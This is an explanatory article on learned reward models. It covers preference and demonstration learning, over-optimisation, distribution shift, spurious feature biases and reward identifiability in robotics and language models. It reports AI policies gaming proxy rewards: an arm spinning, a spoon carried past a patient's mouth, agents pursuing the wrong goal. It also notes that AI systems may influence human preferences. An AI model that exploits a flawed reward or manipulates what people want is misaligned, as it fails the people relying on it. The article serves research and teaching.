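# Adapting Learned Reward Models to New Environments and Correcting Their Feature Biases

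## What is a learned reward model, and how can deployment differ from training?

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgements or demonstrations, that gives a numerical score to what an AI system does. It may score a single state, a written response, or a trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. Engineers use reward models when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. Most people can say which of two summaries is better, or show a robot how to pack a bag, even if they can't specify either task in code. A reward model learned from a limited number of such examples can then score many cases that no person will look at.

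The policy is the system that acts or writes text, and researchers train or select it to score highly under the reward model. The true reward is what people actually want. The learned score is a proxy reward, fitted to examples from one setting (the source domain), but the policy may be used in another (the target domain). A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

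Suppose somebody tells a robot to pack art supplies for a class. In training, the robot has seen only long, thin supplies, such as paintbrushes and pencils, and its reward model gives a high score to putting them in the bag. Now the table holds a block of modelling clay and a toothbrush, and the person wants the clay. The training data doesn't determine whether the score should depend on being an art supply or on being long and thin, and a reward model that relies on shape will rank the toothbrush first. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a similar case to motivate its work on robots. In its example, after demonstrations with a paintbrush, a comparison by appearance might match the paintbrush to a dish scrubber, and a comparison by wording might match it to a toothbrush.

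### Learning a score from comparisons or demonstrations

The commonest raw material for language models is preference data: pairs of behaviours with a label saying which one a judge preferred. To get from labels to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it out, the probability that a judge prefers response a₁ to response a₀, given a prompt s, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

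P(a₁ preferred to a₀ | s) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. It minimises the average loss over the dataset, where the loss for each pair is −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)).

If the reward model gives 2.0 to packing the paintbrush and 0.5 to packing the scrubber, the difference of 1.5 means the predicted probability that a judge prefers the paintbrush is about 0.82. If the judge did prefer it, the loss is 0.20 and training barely changes the scores. If the judge chose the scrubber, the loss is 1.70 and the correction is about four and a half times as strong. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the loss fixes only relative rewards, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.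 The loss also does not depend on why the winner scores higher. Using any feature that separates winners from losers will lower it, and when two features always vary together (confounded features), the data cannot show which one matters.

Roboticists often have demonstrations of good behaviour instead of comparisons. Inferring a reward function from these demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. The problem is ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions could explain what an expert did (textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, including the expert's.

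The standard way of coping comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a demonstrator picks trajectories at random, but with a strong lean towards good ones:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z.

Here τ is a trajectory and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and an extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. With only two trajectories, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. In the original version, R(τ) is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and fitting adjusts the weights until the model's expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations. The method is called "maximum entropy" because, of all the distributions that match those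 totals, it chooses the one that adds no further preferences.

Ziebart and colleagues tested this method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for the predicted fastest route. The method therefore recovers something real about what the drivers cared about. But it can't resolve the packing robot's ambiguity, because a weight on being an art supply and a weight on being long and thin explain the robot's demonstrations equally well, and matching feature totals can't determine which is right.

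### Turning the score into behaviour

There are two main ways of using the finished score. One is reinforcement learning, in which the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Developers seldom let this run free. They maximise

E[R(s, a)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another (zero if they are identical). The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The reason for the penalty is that the reward model learned from outputs of the starting policy, and its scores deserve most trust near there.

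The other way to use a reward model, best-of-N selection, needs no further training. The policy generates N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Selection also shifts the distribution of outputs away from that of the starting policy. The KL divergence between the two is conventionally computed as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and 5.9 for a thousand. Liu and colleagues also describe developers using reward scores to filter machine-written training data.

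Optimising a proxy reward too hard by either route leads to over-optimisation, in which the true reward stops rising or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a gold reward model, a strong reward model that stands in for human judgement. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on the labels, and then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed R = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty above). The score rises to a peak at d = α/(2β), then falls. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. In their set-up, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved along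 the curve but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on training settings.

How far one can safely optimize against a proxy reward model depends on how much preference data it was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as √(min{log M, K}), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. They then tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, best-of-N selection up to 8,192 candidates, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, which is discouraging in practice because a 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth, since log M fitted the results for their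 smallest proxies about as well.

Some errors in a reward model do more damage than others. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, picking the highest scorer partly selects for high noise. Gao and colleagues show that, when both quantities are normally distributed, the share of the apparent gain that is real is Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, half the gain is real, so the true reward keeps rising, and this kind of noise cannot produce the downturn they observed. They attribute the downturn mainly to outputs falling outside the range the reward model was trained on. Their example is answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

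The second kind of error is a feature bias, a systematic scoring error tied to one feature. A judge who misclicks on one pencil adds random error to the packing robot's data. A reward model that scores every thin object highly has a feature bias, and length here is a spurious feature, one that goes along with good behaviour in the training data without making it good. More data of the same kind averages out the misclicks but doesn't reduce the bias, because every new paintbrush fits the same pattern. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the square-root-logarithmic trend held even when 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the trend would survive a feature bias, because the label flips were random, more common on close pairs, and not tied to any particular feature of the responses.

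### Five kinds of distribution shift

Deployment can differ from training in several ways that call for different remedies. In four of the five described below, the true reward stays the same and the old labels remain correct for the old examples. Only a change in human preferences can make those labels out of date.

A new prompt or scene looks like the mildest change, as when the robot packs the same paintbrushes in a cluttered classroom instead of a laboratory. Even this can make a reward model less accurate. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 models that score recordings of real robots from images and text, and reports large performance gaps that vary across scenes and robot bodies. Liu and colleagues find that many language reward models also lose accuracy when questions come from a new domain or difficulty level, or when the reasoning is in an unfamiliar format.

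The clay and the toothbrush are examples of new objects or appearances. Amin and colleagues distinguish two faults that can arise in such cases. First, the reward model may have learned the wrong rule, which produces consistent, predictable errors. In their example, a person demonstrates keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the learned reward amounts to "avoid laptops" when the person meant to keep liquids away from anything water would damage. Second, the rule may be right for everything in the training data, but the model may still make erratic errors, returning an arbitrary number for clay because that data contained none.

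When an environment's dynamics change, the same actions can lead to different results. If the robot has a shorter arm, it must drive round the table to reach the bag, but the person still wants the same items packed. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this case as two environments with the same true reward but different rules of transition between states. A learned reward can encode the old rules by rewarding the particular movements that used to bring success, which then leads the robot to choose the wrong movements under the new rules.

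Developers cause the fourth shift themselves by training the policy. As it trains, its outputs stop resembling those in the preference data, even if every prompt stays the same. For example, a summariser that began with plain paragraphs drifts towards whatever phrasing scores well. Ackermann and colleagues analyse over-optimisation as this kind of shift. They argue that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement everywhere, so the model that best fits human judgement on the starting policy's outputs is generally not the one that fits best on the later policy's outputs. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would therefore not solve the problem. They propose importance weighting, which reweights old comparisons according to how likely the current policy is to produce the outputs being compared.

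A change in human preferences is a different kind of shift. The teacher who wanted art supplies now wants only painting supplies, so the clay no longer belongs in the bag. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how stable such judgements are. They asked 404 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and included six repeated cases. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20% of the time. Models fitted to the least stable participants had error rates 5 to 16% higher than models of stable ones, and those errors grew over time. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others just fluctuated. A developer should follow a considered change of mind and ignore an answer given out of tiredness, but cannot reliably tell them apart from the choices alone. *AI Alignment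 with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds that the AI system may itself influence what people come to want, in which case training can encourage it to do so. *Controllable AI* (2026) observes that a KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts but does not correct an outdated reward.

These shifts occur together in real deployments. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) transferred reward models between public preference datasets and found that prompts, response styles and labelling policies changed together, which made it impossible to attribute the loss of accuracy to any one of them.

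### A wrong reward or a wrong goal

If the robot leaves the clay and packs the toothbrush, the reward model may be at fault, but the same behaviour can also occur when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained game-playing agents on CoinRun, where the only reward comes from reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. They did this even though the reward had been correct throughout. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also distinguish this failure from specification gaming, in which the designers' specification is at fault.

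Policies also tend to favour particular features. In another of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, again with a correct reward, and found that shape usually guided behaviour more strongly than colour. Because these results conflict, it would be rash to use either to predict which feature a new policy will follow. Neither experiment involved a learned reward model, so they are not evidence about what reward models get wrong.

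A faulty reward model and a faulty policy need different fixes. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the coin failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, which changed what the policy trained on but not the reward. For the packing robot, scoring both outcomes with the reward model shows where the fault is. If the toothbrush scores higher than the clay, the reward is wrong, and training the policy better would only make the robot pack toothbrushes more reliably. If the clay scores higher and the robot still reaches for the toothbrush, correcting the reward model won't help.

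## Why do learned rewards depend on object shape and other incidental features?

The packing robot's reward model can score a toothbrush above a block of clay even if its training dataset is large and every label is correct. This can happen whenever several different rewards fit the data equally well. Something other than the data then determines which one the model learns, and that reward may depend on a feature, such as shape, just because it is easy to detect.

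### Two weights and one equation

Suppose the reward model scores each object as

R = w_f · function + w_s · shape,

where function is 1 for an art supply and 0 for anything else, and shape is 1 for a long, thin object and 0 for anything else. Every training comparison sets a paintbrush (1 on both features) against a mug (0 on both). The difference in score is w_f + w_s, so the Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of σ(w_f + w_s) that a judge picks the paintbrush. If judges pick it 88% of the time, the loss is lowest wherever the weights add up to 2, because σ(2) ≈ 0.88. That is one equation with two unknowns.

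Now put the clay (function 1, shape 0) against the toothbrush (function 0, shape 1). The difference in score becomes w_f − w_s, and the equally good fits come apart:

| Weights (function, shape) | Paintbrush over mug | Clay over toothbrush |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

More comparisons of paintbrushes with mugs won't determine the individual weights. A hundred comparisons estimate the sum of the weights with a standard error of about 0.3, and ten thousand reduce that to about 0.03, but they give no information about the difference between the weights. A held-out test from the same source won't reveal the problem either, since every row of the table gets the same result on it. Comparisons of clay with toothbrushes would measure the difference. If judges chose the clay 88%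 of the time, the first weight would have to be 2 larger than the second, and since the weights also add up to 2, they could only be (2, 0).

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out the general theory. If two rewards would generate exactly the same data, no algorithm can tell them apart, however much data it gets. This holds for both preferences and demonstrations, though the sets of indistinguishable rewards differ. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that generate the same data also lead to the same outcome, such as the same best policy. A robot that only ever encounters paintbrushes and mugs would pack the same things under all five rows, but its choices could differ between rows if there were clay on the workbench.

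The problem here comes from missing comparisons, not from using preferences as such. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) restates a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that the choice probabilities for every possible pair of trajectories would determine each trajectory's total reward up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best policy. This result has exceptions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in tasks that end on success or failure, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy without changing any preferences the standard model predicts. With an extra point per step, a robot would score more by taking longer, but comparisons between clips of equal length would never reveal the extra point.

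### How training picks one of the equal fits

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight to lower the loss. When a paintbrush is compared with a mug, the two objects differ by 1 on both features, so both weights change by the same amount. Their sum rises to 2 while their difference stays the same. A model that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1). If earlier training has already attached some value to thin objects, so that the model starts at (0, 1), it ends at (0.5, 1.5). If it starts at (0, 2), the shape weight already accounts for the judges' choices, and the function weight stays at zero. This is one way the order of training can matter.

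A feature can also dominate the reward because the network represents it more strongly, which researchers call salience. Suppose the network's internal signal for shape is c times as strong as its signal for function. Training then changes the shape weight c times as much, and each unit of that weight changes the score c times as much, so shape ends up with c² times the influence. If c is about 1.7 and both weights start at zero, the effective weights are again 0.5 for function and 1.5 for shape. A stronger signal and a head start can thus produce the same faulty reward, and you can't tell from its scores which was responsible. The network's architecture affects c because it determines which properties of the input are easy to extract.

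Real networks aren't linear, but there is direct evidence that their starting point matters. Developers usually build a language reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model, so it doesn't start from zero. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten leading reward models ranked one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. The word probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

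They then trained one small reward model from each family on the same 77,000 comparisons with the same settings. The gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the gap, and in an exploratory test with a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even then. In the two-weight example, no amount of data would have narrowed the gap. The problem is milder here, probably because large preference datasets contain some relevant comparisons, whereas the packing robot's data contain none. One-word answers also show little about how these models score whole responses.

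Learned rewards also depend on the random seeds used in training. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summary comparisons, the largest models had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, so some of the disagreement came from pretraining, before any preference data was used. Disagreement grew when a policy was trained against one of the reward models, because the policy's outputs drifted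 away from the examples on which the reward models agreed.

Chance in training the last layer alone can change a reward model's scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten scoring layers on the same data and the same frozen language model, and they gave substantially different scores to the same responses. Random seeds can't explain every error, however. Some of Eisenstein and colleagues' models unanimously gave a high score to a wordy reply that failed to answer the question. When independently trained models share a mistake, the cause is more likely to be the data or something else they have in common.

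### Accurate reward models that produce failing robots

The most direct evidence from robotics comes from Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the cause of a judge's preference instead of the cause itself. (*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses "reward confusion" for the case where this happens during reward learning.)

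Tien and colleagues used simulated tasks in which the true reward is a known formula. These included Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, Feeding, in which a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a patient's arm. They generated trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour and used the formula to label every pair of trajectories. The largest dataset had 324 trajectories, which yielded 52,326 comparisons. They trained a small neural network on the labels to learn a reward, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps.

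| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Policy success, learned reward | Policy success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed because of the learned rewards, not the policy training. In all three tasks, the failing policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, with totals of 277 and 124 in Feeding.

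The two-weight problem also occurs in the Feeding task. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so moving closer to the mouth was nearly the same as moving towards the back of the head. The reward model learned the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the size of that difference, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Reacher, faster arm movement was correlated with slightly higher reward in the training data. The reward model gave speed only a small weight, but the policy could move the arm far faster than in any of the training data, and it ended up folding the arm and spinning it.

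More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 4% to 10% in Reacher, from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching, and from 6% to 60% in Feeding. Feeding may have improved most because the larger sets contained more of the rare trajectories that break the correlation. The exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With the two larger datasets, its learned reward was no longer clearly higher for the worse policy.

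Other changes to the set-up show what tempts a reward model away from the cause:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing inputs that play no part in the true reward, such as the speed of the joints, greatly improved Reacher. It didn't help Feeding, where the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth, is one that the true reward also uses.
- **Missing inputs.** When the reward model for Feeding had no information about the food itself, it put too much weight on the spoon's position and on irrelevant joint movements. In that comparison success fell from 97% to 4%, as the robot delivered the spoon but spilled the food.
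- **Complicated causes.** A proper scratch depends on contact, movement and force together. The model never learned this combination from the raw measurements, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

Using a larger network did not reliably fix the problem. In one comparison, the larger reward model was closer to the true reward on the training trajectories but further from it on the states the policy later visited. Label noise had a similar effect. In one set of runs where about 3% of the labels were wrong, adding more data made the policy worse. Random errors may average out within the range of the training data but still change how the model extrapolates beyond it, so they may do more harm than the previous section suggested.

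Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons that involved the current policy's own trajectories, ten new ones in each of 50 rounds. These should have included the behaviour that the reward model misjudged, yet the policies stayed poor. This result is harder to reconcile with the two-weight example. The researchers describe the test as preliminary and don't explain the outcome. All of their labels came from formulas and their networks were tiny, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger systems. The experiments do show that a reward model can pass a large held-out test and still lead a policy to useless behaviour.

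### Grey road, green grass

Colour can become tied to a reward in the same way. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for a simulated racing car, the best of them from 500 human comparisons. The car planned its actions by using a learned simulator to predict where candidate manoeuvres would lead and the reward model to score those predictions. The track layout varied between trials, but the road was always grey and the grass always green.

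The car coped when the researchers turned it round to drive the other way, and widening the road barely reduced its performance. It also coped when they changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but its performance dropped significantly when they changed both. According to the researchers, the reward model had most likely learned to associate grey with road, where the car should stay, and green with grass, which it should avoid. That would fit these results, since one familiar colour would still be enough to tell the two surfaces apart.

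This explanation is still an inference. Kazantzidis and colleagues give no figures for the colour tests. The learned simulator and the encoder that compresses each image were also trained on grey roads and green grass, so either could have distorted the scene before it reached a sound reward model.

### Does shape beat colour?

In maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues' agents followed colour, while Brown and Young's mostly followed shape. All of these agents trained on a known, correct reward, so the results apply to learned reward models only by analogy. But simple mazes let researchers train hundreds of agents and change one thing at a time.

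Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the colour result with more than 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes. In the original test, agents trained to reach a yellow line chose between a yellow gem and a red line. The test was not quite fair, because shrinking the image before the agent received it erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a smaller maze in which both objects stayed visible and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still chose the yellow gem over the red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead of red.

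The explanation is how computers store colour. An agent receives three separate images, or channels, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and the green channels. Some agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line in the red channel, where a green line does not appear, so they went to the gem. For agents that used the green channel, a green line looked just like the original goal. To test this idea, the researchers had agents choose between red and green lines on a black background. These choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how often each agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. The apparent preference for shape or colour was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of channel, and retraining with another seed could reverse it.

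Colour channels don't explain every preference. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background had only one channel to use, yet they split roughly evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why. Among 512 agents trained with different random seeds to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly favoured a white gem over a yellow line.

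Brown and Young trained 12 of their 108 agents on a single goal and the other 96 on two goals in sequence, then tested each on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object correctly predicted, in about 90% of held-out pairs, which object an agent would choose more often. The agents tended to favour shape, with exceptions such as an agent trained on a red diamond, which mainly pursued red things. The mathematical model fitted to the agents gave feature strengths of 8.9 for a cross, 6.1 for a plus or a ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. The red-diamond agent's behaviour fits this ranking, since red is stronger than diamond.

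Their model is a larger version of the two-weight example. Each stage of training changes the weights according to

new weights = old weights + k · Sᵀφ,

where φ lists the features of the current goal, S encodes how salient each feature is, and k is just large enough to bring the goal's value up to a fixed target. Features that the current goal lacks keep most of the value they had, so early goals persist. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. If a shared feature already supplies most of the target value, little is left for a new one to learn. Agents trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued the cross shape much less than agents trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order could change the result when the two goals shared a feature. The effect of order was modest overall, however,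 because a version of the model that ignored order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

The two maze studies conflict less than they seem to. In Langosco and colleagues' larger mazes, the objects could shrink to between one and four pixels, which leaves little shape to learn. In the cleaner version, yellow overlapped with the test colours in the red and green channels. Brown and Young's red, green and blue objects each used a single channel and had shapes large enough to tell apart. Brown and Young also used a different network and only one seed per agent, so their ranking of features may not hold for other architectures.

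An image-based reward model could plausibly develop similar accidental biases, because it receives the same three colour channels as the maze agent and trains by the same kind of gradient descent. However, it learns from labelled comparisons instead of trial and error in a maze.

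## When does a reward inferred from demonstrations still work in a changed environment?

Suppose the packing robot gets a shorter arm or moves to another room, while the teacher still wants the same things in the bag. A policy copied from the old demonstrations will probably fail because the same movements no longer produce the same results. The usual argument for inferring a reward instead, given in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that even a slight change in transition noise can make a policy unusable without affecting the reward. This holds for the true reward, but an inferred reward may also reflect the old environment.

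### Why one environment leaves the reward ambiguous

An expert may choose an action because it pays off now or because it leads somewhere good, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much this leaves open. They assume a demonstrator who takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes, and who discounts future reward by a factor γ per step. Pick any function v that gives a number to each state. Then the reward

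r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, λ measures how random the demonstrator is, and the sum runs over all next states. An environment with 100 states therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined, even for an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly.

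This freedom is closely related to potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping doesn't change the best policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the added terms cancel along a trajectory, because each step adds the potential of the state it enters and the next step subtracts it. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't control the starting state s₀, and with discounting the first term approaches zero in a long task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the converse, that if nothing is known about the environment, shaping is the only change to a transition-based reward guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding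 a constant.

Shaping does no harm under new dynamics as long as the reward uses the state the robot actually reaches. It causes problems when the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, because the old dynamics then determine the value of Φ(s′).

Suppose the robot is holding a paintbrush midway between the bag and an empty corner. Steering left takes it to the bag, where packing earns 10 and ends the task. Steering right takes it to the corner, where it earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, steering left is worth 9 and steering right is worth 0. Let Φ be the highest discounted total reward available from each state, which is 9 at the start, 10 at the bag and 0 in the corner. The shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for steering left, 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9 for steering right, and 10 − 10 = 0 for packing. Now suppose somebody fits new wheels with the wiring reversed, so steering left leads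 to the corner.

| First action | True total, old wheels | Shaped total, old wheels | True total, new wheels | Shaped total, new wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | −9 | 9 | −9 |

Both rewards score left 9 points higher with the old wheels. The shaped reward still scores left higher with the new wheels, and the robot carries the paintbrush to the corner.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators behave, no algorithm can use demonstrations from one set of transition rules to guarantee a reward with the right optimal policies under another. A similar result covers changes in the discount factor. A guarantee requires restricting the kinds of reward allowed or collecting demonstrations in more than one environment.

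### Restricting the reward to states

Fu and colleagues take the first route. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy together with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy:

D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a|s)),

where f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and π is now the policy in training. The function g is the reward they want to keep, and h is there to absorb any shaping.

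In each round, the policy generates trajectories and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the demonstrations. The policy then trains on the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. When the policy matches the expert, the optimal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, which requires f = log π. f then equals each action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value. In the wheel example, the advantages of left and right are 0 and −9, the same numbers that led the robot to the corner.

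This is why g depends only on the state. Without the action as an input, g can't reward steering left, so information about which way to steer has to go into h, which the engineer discards before training a policy in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant under three conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have only one possible outcome, and the environment must be "decomposable". Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, and an environment is decomposable if chains of these links connect all its states. An environment where a robot always alternates between the workbench and the bag isn't decomposable. Adding 1 to the reward at the workbench and subtracting 1/γ at the bag would never change the robot's behaviour, so that change can't be ruled out from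 demonstrations.

Cao and colleagues found the original treatment of this condition imprecise about the role of actions. If there is only one action and its outcome is random, all the states may be linked, yet watching an expert reveals nothing about the reward. Their corrected version also covers random environments, but in those it requires each state to have at least as many sufficiently different actions as possible next states.

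Fu and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In a maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right at test time. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. When the reward could also depend on actions, the learned reward favored the old path, which was now blocked. GAIL, which copies behavior without recovering a reward, scored −29.9, and an earlier adversarial method scored about −40 (higher is better).

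In the second test, the researchers shrank and disabled the two front legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. With the state-only AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. The copied policy scored −58.8 and didn't move forward at all. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The same training algorithm produced the 130.3 and the 315.5, so most of that gap probably comes from the learned reward. The learned reward transferred well enough to produce a new gait, but it was clearly worse than the true reward.

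Restricting the reward to states also has a drawback when the environment stays the same. In an ordinary imitation test on the simulated HalfCheetah robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. If people care about how the robot does something, such as how hard it grips, a reward that ignores actions may not capture what they want.

### Watching the expert in several environments

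The alternative is to collect more informative demonstrations. If an expert steers left with the old wheels and right with the new ones, the demonstrations fit a reward for packing but not one for steering left. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two experts with the same reward identify it up to a constant if the experts' environments or discount factors differ sufficiently.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments differ enough for experts' demonstrations in both to identify the reward. For each action a, the test places the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, then stacks the results for all actions. Here I is the identity matrix, γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the transition probabilities in the two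 environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The two experts' value functions have |S| unknowns each, and the one that stays undetermined corresponds to the constant, which doesn't affect the optimal policy. In an experiment with 18 states, all 100 randomly generated cases reached the required rank of 35.

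Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward remains ambiguous, however many experts are observed, in any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that changes over time regardless of what anybody does. A demonstrator who enjoys a north wind but can't influence it will behave just like one who doesn't care. This ambiguity needn't matter, since the robot can't influence the wind either. In a windy grid with 400 states, demonstrations under four wind patterns never identified the reward, yet the recovered reward produced the right policy under a new pattern. Their general condition is that a reward compatible with the observed experts will work in a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further.

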